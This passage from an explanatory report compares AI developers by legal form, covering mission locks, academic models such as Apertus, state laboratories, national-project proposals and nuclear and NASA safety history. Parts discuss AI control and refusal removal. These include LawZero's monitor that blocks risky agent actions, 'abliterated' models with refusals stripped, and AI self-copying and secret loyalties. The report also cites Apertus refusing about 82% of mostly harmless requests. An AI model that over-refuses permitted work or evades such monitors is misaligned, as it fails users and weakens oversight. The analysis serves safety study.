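The company's absorption into SpaceX in 2026 removed any practical chance that investors would restore the status without Musk's agreement.

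Losing the status may have made no difference to safety. It had never let an outsider stop a release, and Musk ran the company before and after. xAI had launched its first chatbot, Grok, only six months before the change, so there is almost no earlier conduct to compare with what followed.

### Who can remove a lock

At all three companies, a mission lock depended on people who were already powerful. Musk could drop xAI's because nobody there could stop him, and Google could refuse DeepMind one because it owned the company outright. Anthropic's founders and employees seem able to overrule the Trust together, although they have not tried. None of these arrangements needed a public official's approval. OpenAI's did because a charity controlled it, and two attorneys general forced the company to change its plan. An outside official with legal powers may therefore protect a mission lock better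 than a clever share structure.

It is much harder to learn from these companies whether a lock makes AI safer. xAI and Anthropic differ in almost everything that might affect safety, including what their founders believe. Comparing Anthropic with DeepMind is more useful, because both sets of founders wanted a lock and only one got it. Researchers sometimes study schools similarly, by comparing pupils who won a place with applicants who were turned down. This removes some of the selection effect, since both groups wanted to attend.

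But Google did not refuse DeepMind at random. It is a rich parent company with a large advertising business, and it could affect DeepMind's conduct in many other ways. Anthropic's Trust has also had its full powers for too little time to judge their effect. The trustees had no majority on the board before 2026, so a majority cannot explain why Anthropic was more careful than DeepMind before then, if it was.

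## Universities, non-profit institutes and joint projects

Universities and independent institutes have built several large language models, but none close to the frontier. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, they have no investors wanting a return whom a mission lock has to restrain, which might make them a natural place to build a dangerous technology carefully.

### BLOOM, OLMo and Apertus

*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The model came from BigScience, a year-long research collaboration coordinated by the company Hugging Face. A French public grant provided the computing on Jean Zay, a government-funded supercomputer. More than 1,200 people registered and divided the work among 30 working groups, whose chairs organised themselves.

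The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a non-profit in Seattle with a staff of roughly 200. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started it in 2014, and a fund linked to his estate still provides much of its money. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents Ai2's models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 released the data, code and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) as well as the weights (the parameters' final values).

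Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released the first version in September 2025 and Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, each in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, CSCS provided more than 10 million processor hours, and the telecoms company Swisscom was the most notable outside partner. The ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* reports a further 20 million Swiss francs of public money for 2025 to 2028. Two EPFL professors and an ETH research scientist lead the project.

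| | BLOOM | Olmo 3 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 176 billion parameters | 32 billion | 70 billion |
| Main support | French public computing grant | Allen philanthropy, and since 2025 a US science agency and Nvidia | Swiss public money and computing, with company partners |
| Who runs it | Self-organised working groups | Managers under a non-profit board | Three researchers at two public universities |
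| What outsiders can download | Weights and code | Weights, code, data and checkpoints | Weights, code, data and checkpoints |
| Main condition of use | Licence that forbids certain uses | Permissive licence | Permissive licence and an acceptable-use policy |

Their legal form did not make these groups public-spirited. *BigScience* (2022), a case study by project members, reports that the original request for computing time already listed openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values. The selection effect is therefore at least as strong here as at Anthropic.

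### How far behind they are

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a model is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. The larger Apertus 1.5 model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations. For the first version, the formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, close to the 6.74 × 10²⁴ that *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports from a more detailed calculation.

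In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, around 70 times as many. Companies have released more capable models since then, so the gap to the most advanced models of late 2026 is probably wider.

The gap was much narrower four years earlier. Public projects have since increased their training compute quickly, but companies have increased theirs faster. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, which implies about 3.9 × 10²³ operations. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which implies about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, six to seven times as many.

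Alps, the supercomputer used to train Apertus, is among the most powerful in the world. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that 4,096 of its processors could train their larger model in about 90 days. At that rate, all 10,752 processors would need about seven years to do as much computation as Grok 4's training took, even with no loss of efficiency and no other users. Alps has many other users, and one of them needed the whole machine for about two weeks during the training of Apertus 1.5. In those weeks, the training could run only at night and at weekends.

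Researchers noticed this trend well before Apertus. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of new American AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) linked the shortage of computing power to a fall in purely academic work on the most demanding topics, and feared that fewer people outside companies would be able to scrutinise the models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry.

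The main shortage is money, since the Swiss team showed that it could run thousands of processors together efficiently. Ai2 has the same problem. GeekWire reports that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in 2026 because he wanted to work on AI at the largest scale. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to ask whether trying to keep pace was the best use of donations. OpenAI's founders faced the same problem in 2017 and responded by creating a company.

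Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Swiss project Apertus, told CSCS (2026) that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A university could probably build a frontier model if a government gave it enough money, but none has done so.

### Safety tests on open models

Apertus has the most detailed safety process of the three projects. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe three stages:

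1. They train the model to behave safely in ordinary use. Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples in the first round of this training teach it to refuse, so most of the safety training comes later.
2. They run standard tests for bias, toxic language, compliance with harmful requests and dangerous knowledge.
3. They examine every release candidate by hand for its usefulness in making weapons or abusing children, among other harms, and give independent outsiders early access.

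The third stage can block a release over a single risk that is both likely and severe. The first Apertus release had a looser check, in which the team tested the models by hand for similar dangers and found nothing that would have justified a delay. There is no public sign that the stricter review has stopped a model either, so it is evidence of the team's effort more than of how the team acts when it finds a serious risk.

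The review also accounts for the fact that anyone who has an open model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Xu and colleagues therefore make "abliterated" copies, from which they have removed the tendency to refuse, test what those copies can do, and give them to outside testers. The project tries to publish everything, but it withholds the detailed criteria because a list of what makes a model useful to a weapons maker could itself help one.

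Their standard tests allow a small comparison between types of developer. The table's third column shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with, including requests that used known tricks. The last column shows the share of questions about hazardous knowledge that it answered correctly, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Developer | Complied with harmful requests | Hazardous knowledge |
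|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | Alibaba, a company | 1.6% | 45.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Ai2, a non-profit | 21.0% | 49.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Public universities | 26.5% | 53.5% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Public universities | 29.1% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta, a company | 39.2% | 57.1% |

Two companies have the best and worst results, with the universities and the non-profit in between. Five models are too few to say much about legal form, and they differ in size and age. But the table doesn't support the idea that academic models are better at refusing harmful requests.

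Xu and colleagues consider their models safe to release mainly because the models' limited capabilities, rather than their refusals, protect against misuse. This is a reasonable defence for a model far behind the frontier, but it would disappear if a university caught up. The good safety record of academic models so far is therefore weak evidence of how safely universities would handle a frontier model.

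### Models that nobody can recall

A developer cannot take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them. BigScience tried to limit misuse through its licence, which *Stronger Together* (2023) reprints. The licence gives BigScience grounds for legal action against someone who breaks its terms, but it cannot stop that person's copy from working.

Before users download Apertus 1.5, the Swiss team asks them to accept an acceptable-use policy and share an email address, which it can use to tell them about updates. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model's information page, strongly advises users to fetch new weights every six months, partly because the team removes personal data on request. A malicious user won't follow this advice. If researchers discovered a dangerous ability a year after release, every existing copy would still have it. A company that runs a model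 only on its own servers could withdraw it the same day.

This is a serious objection to open weights, but not to universities as such, because companies such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released weights too. A university could keep a dangerous model private, though it would then lose much of the outside scrutiny that makes academic development attractive.

A university would also have to protect the model's weights from theft. The Swiss AI Initiative draws on more than 800 researchers at over ten institutions, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, and the Alps supercomputer serves many unrelated projects. These conditions suit open science, but they would be a liability for a model that foreign intelligence agencies wanted to steal. A university that tightened its security enough to protect such a model would start to resemble a weapons laboratory.

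### Publication, prestige and outside money

The best argument for academic development is that outsiders can check the work. With Apertus and Olmo, they can inspect the training data, repeat an experiment on an early checkpoint, and see when an unwanted behaviour first appeared. The Swiss team behind Apertus runs a public platform for such studies that also collects negative results. In one case, a method for detecting false answers worked on a Meta model but failed on Apertus. The researchers traced the failure to internal signals that grew about a hundredfold in the deeper layers, and the method worked once they corrected for this growth.

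Academic researchers can also publish results about their own models that would embarrass a company trying to sell them. Xu and colleagues report that their larger model gave false answers to about 60% of short factual questions, up from 54% for its predecessor. Outsiders also check the project's documentation. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) rated the project's training data summary highly for completeness but gave it only 48 out of 100 for the clarity of its general information.

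Freedom from sales pressure may also explain why, after safety training, the smaller Apertus model refused about 82% of a difficult set of requests that look dangerous but are mostly harmless. Before most of that training, it had refused under 4%. The team acknowledges that some of the requests deserved a refusal, but a company might have hesitated to release a model that refused its customers' requests so often. The high refusal rate could also be a training mistake, so it is weak evidence of greater caution.

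Researchers also face pressure to release models, because their careers depend on publishing and being first, and they get no such reward for quietly shelving a risky model. Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, by a departing researcher, recalls that the institute had planned to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025. The release slipped to later that year because the team got a chance to train a bigger model, not because of safety concerns. Governments that pay for "sovereign" AI, which would make a country less dependent on foreign suppliers, may also want results to show voters.

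Money from companies can also limit academic independence. According to Jon Peddie Research, Ai2's largest recent project has a five-year budget of $152 million, with $75 million from the US government's National Science Foundation and $77 million in money and equipment from Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly every frontier developer. There is no evidence that Nvidia has interfered with Ai2's research, but an institute that gets about half of a project's budget from one supplier has a reason to avoid offending it, which gives the supplier the same informal control that Microsoft had over OpenAI.

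Companies can also weaken an institute by hiring its staff. GeekWire reports that Ai2 lost its chief executive and some of its leading researchers to Microsoft in March 2026. A non-profit cannot offer shares that might be worth millions, so one that trained a frontier model would struggle to keep the people who understood it best.

### Checking company models from outside

Universities and institutes can contribute to safety without training a frontier model. Testing takes far less computation than training. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a test that generates 100 million tokens with a model the size of Apertus would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/500,000 of the computation used to train Apertus.

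Access is harder to get than computing. How much an outside tester can learn depends on what the company shares:

| What the tester receives | What the tester can find out |
|---|---|
| The same product as customers | How often it gives harmful or false answers |
| A version without safeguards | What it could do for someone who got round them |
| The weights, or a secure way to study them | Why it behaves as it does, and what further training could bring out |
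| Training data and earlier checkpoints | Where and when a behaviour arose |
| Internal records and staff interviews | Whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results |

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that testers who can only send a model questions will miss important failures. Companies reply, with some justification, that every extra person with access to the weights is a security risk. A compromise would be to let testers study a model on the company's own computers without copying it.

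Testers also need protection from the developer, which can close the account of someone who probes its model for dangerous answers, since such requests often break its terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who do this research in good faith. The promise would help people test released products, but it would not give them access to a version without safeguards.

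Legal form may matter more for organisations that test AI systems than for those that develop them. A buyer cannot tell whether a tester was thorough or went easy on a client, which is the kind of contract failure that Hansmann thought non-profits could reduce. But a non-profit tester still depends on companies for access. If a company can choose its testers, set their deadline and approve what they publish, they will not be independent just because they have no owners. A law that gave qualified testers a right of access would help more than non-profit status.

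### Shared computing and LawZero

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by sharing publicly owned computers. In 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative planned to distribute 10 to 20 million processor hours among research projects, including some outside Switzerland. The main training run for the first large Apertus model took about 6 million, so a full year's allocation would be enough for two or three such runs, and the initiative divides it among many teams. The United States began a similar programme, the National AI Research Resource pilot, in 2024. Ai2's new computing cluster, funded by the National Science Foundation and Nvidia, has also come online. Researchers have used shared computing to build BLOOM and Apertus and to run many smaller studies. It suits safety research on moderate-sized models, but it has not put any university near the frontier.

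Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. He doubts it is wise to build agents (AI systems that pursue goals on their own) before anyone knows how to control them. LawZero wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals. When a company's agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the action would be blocked if that probability was too high.

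For example, an agent might request permission to delete a set of files. If the Scientist AI estimated a 3% chance of serious damage and the limit was 1%, the agent would have to stop. This design separates the checker's reward from the agent's success, much as a mission lock separates directors from investors. It will work only if the Scientist AI's estimates are accurate and the developer sets a strict limit and obeys it.

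At its launch, LawZero had a research plan but no working system. Bengio said that the checking system must be at least as capable as the agent it monitors, and that he hoped a smaller demonstration would persuade donors, governments or companies to pay for a full-sized one. The computing gap therefore affects LawZero too, even though it is not trying to win the race. If the method works, its best chance of wide use is probably adoption by the companies themselves, which LawZero cannot compel.

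### Competing designs for a "CERN for AI"

More than twenty countries jointly fund CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, because none wanted to pay for its machines alone. Many people have proposed a "CERN for AI", but they have very different institutions in mind.

*Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a large European institute to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) considers a joint project for safety research, which would need access to the most advanced models but would not necessarily compete to build them. Ho and colleagues worry that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be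 the only body in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from doing so.

This difference matters in the race model described earlier, where one careful team barely lowers the danger when it faces several reckless rivals. An institute that merely joined the race would therefore do little to reduce the danger, though its research might still be useful. If all the teams merged into one, that team would have no reason to cut back on safety, and the danger in the model would fall to zero.

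The single consortium has the strongest theoretical case but is the hardest to create. Every country able to train frontier models would have to join or accept the ban, and trust the others not to cheat. One organisation would also hold enormous power, with no competitor to expose its mistakes. Its secrecy would make the comparison with CERN rather misleading, because CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

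So far, these proposals have produced a much smaller pilot, RAISE, which the European Commission launched in November 2025 to pool computing, data and researchers for AI in science. It started with about €107 million, far less than frontier companies spend in a year, and is meant to help scientists use AI rather than to build the most capable models safely. It therefore does not test whether an international body could develop frontier AI more carefully than a company.

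### Rivals that test each other's models

Companies can also cooperate without creating a new institution. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August.

Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's general chat models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, did well by comparison. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which avoided errors but made the models less useful.

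A rival company is in some ways a better tester than a university because it has skilled staff, plenty of computing power and a strong reason to look for faults. But it also gains when a competitor looks bad, and two companies that expect to test each other again may soften their criticism. These tests covered models that were already on sale, so neither company could use them to stop the other from releasing a model.

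The arrangement was also voluntary. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to its models over a breach of its terms, though it said access for safety tests would continue. Neither a charity's control of OpenAI nor Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation required them to cooperate, and two ordinary companies could have made the same deal. The exercise would be more valuable if it took place before the models were released and a third party, such as a university or institute, chose the tests and published the results.

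## State-owned developers and proposals for a national project

Several governments own or fund AI developers, but none of these developers has publicly released a frontier model, so there is almost no direct evidence on whether a state would build frontier AI more safely than a company. The debate over a national project relies mainly on theory and on how governments have managed other dangerous technologies.

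### The Technology Innovation Institute

The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body. It came closest to the frontier in 2023 with Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), the institute's own paper, ranked it among the three best language models in the world, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. By the formula used earlier, training the model took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

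The institute's more recent releases are much smaller. Falcon H1R, whose release Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) reported in January, has about 7.6 billion parameters. Scientific Computing World's *TII launches Falcon Reasoning* reports that the institute compared it with open models of 14 to 47 billion parameters. Matching larger models is an achievement, but we can learn little from a model this small about how a state body would handle dangerous capabilities.

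The institute promised in May 2024 to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in France in February 2025. It was one of the 16 original signatories of the voluntary commitments reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list that was online in December 2025, still listed the institute among the signatories without a framework. Five private companies, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), also lacked one, so state ownership does not obviously explain the delay.

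G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, had published a safety framework. It had also received a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft and wanted American chips, which gave it a reason to reassure foreigners. Publishing a framework is also weak evidence of safe practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve published frameworks and found vague commitments and a median score of about 18%.

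Abu Dhabi's government owns the institute, makes the rules for it and is also a customer for its models. Its Department of Government Enablement has described plans to use Falcon in the emirate's public services platform. The institute still depended on an American company, because it trained the Falcon models on Amazon's cloud. State ownership therefore does not rule out informal control by a supplier.

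### Chinese state laboratories

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence opened in 2018 with support from the city government and China's science ministry. It is legally a non-profit, so "state-funded" describes it better than "state-owned". In 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The comparison overstates Wu Dao's relative scale because the model used only some of its parameters for each token. Tang Jie, who led the project, also co-founded the company Zhipu. China's most capable models now come mostly from companies.

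The academy has since concentrated on research models and tools for evaluating other developers' work. In March 2024 it co-hosted a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists proposed "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. The meeting was useful diplomacy, but it did not oblige the academy to withhold any model.

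China's three large state telecom companies also develop models. China Telecom's TeleChat2 has 115 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is close to the figure for the Swiss universities' largest model and roughly a seventieth of the estimate for Grok 4. China Telecom's technical report mainly covers training methods and benchmark scores. China Mobile's model family is called Jiutian, and China Unicom's is called Yuanjing. The twelve developers with published policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* did not include any of the three companies or the Beijing academy.

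METR's count also leaves out the most substantial safety work by a Chinese state-backed laboratory. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a framework with two thresholds for each risk. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed or released without them. The laboratory then tested recent models from several developers for seven risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. It found that none had crossed a red line, though most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion.

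This shows that a state-backed body can do serious safety testing and publish it. However, most of the models it tested belonged to other developers, and the laboratory had no valuable frontier product of its own to delay. Chinese law also requires a government security assessment before any developer, state-owned or private, offers a chatbot to the public. Much of that assessment concerns forbidden content, including political content, so passing it is weak evidence that a model is safe in other ways.

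No state-owned developer has publicly had to decide whether to hold back a frontier model that its government badly wanted. Military or intelligence agencies may have more advanced systems than they admit, but outsiders cannot assess the safety of those systems.

### Influence without ownership

A government can shape AI development without owning a developer. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually begins with subsidies, purchases, shareholdings and national-security vetoes. He cites reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the American government a 5% stake. At the $852 billion valuation mentioned earlier, that stake would be worth about $43 billion. Non-voting shares would give the government part of the surplus but no say over who runs the company.

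Export controls can let a government control a release without owning a share of the developer. In 2026 the American government used them to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 for cybersecurity reasons, according to Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*. Governments also have influence as customers, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

A government therefore doesn't need to own a developer to stop a dangerous model. Ownership would give officials more control over what the developer builds and let them replace its managers without waiting for a breach of contract. But it would create a conflict of interest, because the government would be regulating a developer it owns. Even a small shareholding creates some of this conflict. If a halt cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a government with 5% of the company would lose about $4.3 billion.

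### What a national project might look like

The best-known proposal is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission advises Congress, and its twelve members unanimously called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. They recommended two specific steps:

- Congress would fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.
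- The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which puts government orders at the front of the queue.

Despite its name, this programme would leave much of the work to private companies. Neither step mentions safety. Contractors would still profit from cutting costs, and Hart and colleagues' prisons model predicts that they would cut them too far if their contracts failed to specify safety properly.

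Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for public ownership, arguing that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Altman as saying that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path. Adam Thierer replies in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for political control.

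Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to make a centralised US project less dangerous, without taking a side on whether the United States should start one. Under her proposals, Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse new training runs. Staff would report dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a listed capability appeared. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The project would have to remain willing to give up the race if it could not find a safe way to build AGI.

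### Fewer racers, but more hostile ones

A national project would reduce the number of developers racing each other at home. Suppose five moderately hostile companies, with an enmity of 0.5, merge into two national projects. In the race model's figures given earlier, the mergers cut the chance of disaster from 60% to zero if nobody knows any team's capability. If the mergers also double the enmity, the chance falls only to 50%. If the enmity doubles and everyone knows everyone's capability, the chance stays at 67%.

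Hostility between states could easily rise. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivalry makes states accept risks they would otherwise refuse. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that a race encourages states to move resources from research on controlling AI to research on making it more capable. It also finds a tension in the case for racing. People usually want to win because they expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to overpower any rival's army. But the more powerful they expect it to be, the worse they should expect the consequences to be if nobody can control it.

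*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, considers whether the United States could increase its lead over China by pooling its computing, and so have more time for safety work near the end of development. For example, pooling might increase a six-month lead to twelve months. But if China responded with its own national project and gained eight months, the American lead would shrink to four months, less than before. Forethought thinks China would probably speed up, but is unsure by how much.

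A government that founds a project to beat China may also find it hard to pause when it is close to winning. Regulation could reduce racing between companies without merging them, and companies sometimes compete to look safer or to find faults in one another's models.

One reply to Forethought is that each additional project is another chance to build something uncontrollable. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 23%. A single project would be safer unless its own chance exceeded that figure. The argument for centralisation is weaker if the projects use similar methods, because they would then tend to fail or succeed together.

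Another reply is that a central project would slow AI progress considerably. Forethought treats bureaucracy and lost innovation mainly as reasons the American lead might not grow. People who think AI is moving too fast might welcome this delay, as they might the delays that mission locks cause. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) later explored development shared between governments, which could address the rivalry more directly. It described most of the work as unfinished.

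### Security and sabotage

Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies might be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their models. A single project would also have fewer security systems that could fail.

A national project would, however, be a more attractive target for spies. The Manhattan Project worked under wartime secrecy, yet Klaus Fuchs and others gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb. Forethought suggests that a government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies. This seems a cheaper way to get much of the security benefit, if the companies cooperate.

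A national project could face sabotage as well as theft. Hendrycks and colleagues reject what they call the "Monopoly Strategy", in which one government races to build superintelligence first. Such a project would be hard to hide, and a rival that expected permanent defeat might sabotage it or attack its data centres. They think the threat of sabotage could deter every major power from trying. Their argument is strongest against an openly declared race for dominance. A national project that concentrated on safety might alarm rivals less, but only if they believed safety was its real purpose.

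### Who would control the project

Supporters of public ownership can fairly point out that nobody elected the heads of AI companies, whereas voters can remove a government and legislators can question its officials. But secrecy weakens this authority, since voters cannot judge work they do not know about. Leicht describes American control of frontier AI as increasingly belonging to the president alone, with Congress unable to act. If he is right, a national project might answer more to the president than to the public.

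Forethought's main objection is that a single national project would concentrate power. Several companies have the technical skill to expose one another's misconduct, and customers can switch between them. A single project would remove these checks and tie the most capable AI closely to the state. The project's leaders might be able to give the AI secret loyalties, and few outsiders would know enough to notice. At worst, a small group could use the AI to seize permanent control of the country.

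Forethought proposes that a government limit the project's role to the initial training and safety testing of models, then require it to share models nearly as good as its best with competing companies. But it doubts that rules alone would be enough, because a very powerful project could later ignore them. A similar objection applies to mission locks at companies, but a state project might also control the police and army that enforce the rules.

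Forethought guesses that centralisation is "probably net bad", but stresses that it is very uncertain. Part of the disagreement is about whether misaligned AI or dictatorship is the worse risk. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field estimate. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in order to reduce it modestly.

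### The nuclear weapons complex

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. AI differs from a bomb in many ways, but the nuclear weapons complex still provides evidence of how an agency treats safety when it also sets production targets.

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the Manhattan Project. From 1954 the commission also promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Critics saw a conflict between these duties, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave civilian safety to a separate regulator. The weapons plants got no separate regulator and passed to the Department of Energy, which largely supervised itself.

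The results were poor. In December 1949, the Hanford plant in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine, partly to help the military learn to detect Soviet plants. Nearby residents found out in 1986. Rocky Flats near Denver, where workers made plutonium parts for bombs, had serious fires in 1957 and 1969. In 1989 federal agents raided the plant, which belonged to another part of the government, over environmental crimes. Its contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty and paid an $18.5 million fine.

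In *Complex Cleanup* (1991), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, traced the contamination to the urgency of weapons production, neglect of health and the environment, and decades of self-regulation without independent oversight. Ignorance also contributed, since some of the waste practices were common in industry at the time. There was some profit motive, since companies ran the plants for a fee. But the demand for more weapons came from the government, and secrecy hid the harm from people who might have objected.

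Congress created an outside safety board for the nuclear weapons plants in 1988. The board can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot order a plant to shut down. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a much stronger board for AI, with the power to make binding decisions.

### NASA and its lost shuttles

NASA, the American space agency, had no shareholders, but the inquiries into the loss of two space shuttles both found that it had been under pressure to keep to a schedule. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a cheap and routine way to reach space. NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and aimed for 24 a year by 1990.

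On the evening before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that cold could make the rockets' rubber seals fail. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board.

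The presidential commission under William Rogers concluded that Thiokol had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. So a private company's commercial interest contributed, but the pressure came from a state agency. The commission also found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' original objection.

In 2003 foam struck the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Engineers tried three times to get images of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests, and the shuttle broke up on its return. The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had been pressing to finish a stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Managers had a screensaver that counted down to the date. NASA's safety staff also depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, which made it harder to challenge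 the programme.

These inquiries are good evidence that production pressure can exist without a profit motive. A public agency needs money from politicians, and its managers want to show results. An official who fears losing an AI race to China could have at least as strong a reason to skip a test as an executive who fears losing customers.

NASA's shuttle accidents do not show that state projects are less safe than private ones. Investigators studied NASA because it had failed, and there was no private shuttle for comparison. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also pointed to a better example within the same government. After the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people in 1963, the US Navy created a programme called SUBSAFE to certify that its submarines could survive flooding. Its technical authorities did not answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The Navy has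 not lost a certified submarine since. Both agencies belonged to the state, so state ownership cannot explain the difference. The separation of safety from schedule is a plausible part of the explanation.

The board recommended a similar separation at NASA, with an independent technical authority that had its own funding. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals would apply much the same idea to AI. She also wants an urgent warning system modelled on one used by American intelligence agencies. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Faster reporting alone would not have saved *Challenger*, because managers had already settled the objection at a lower level. Her plan is stronger on this point because reports would also go directly to auditors and a separate risk team, and staff could dissent anonymously.

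Congress would need to give such a board its powers before the project began, because once a government believed it was losing the race, it would have little reason to create a body that could stop the project.

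## Safety ratings compared by type of developer

Several outside groups grade AI developers on their safety work or openness. They rate a company controlled by a charity, a company with a trust and ordinary companies on the same scale, which allows a fairly direct comparison of legal forms.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies in six domains:

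- risk assessment, including tests for dangerous abilities;
- current harms, including safety benchmarks, incidents and military use;
- safety frameworks;
- existential safety, meaning plans to control far more capable AI;
- governance and accountability, including legal structure and protection for whistleblowers;
- information sharing, including lobbying on safety laws.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

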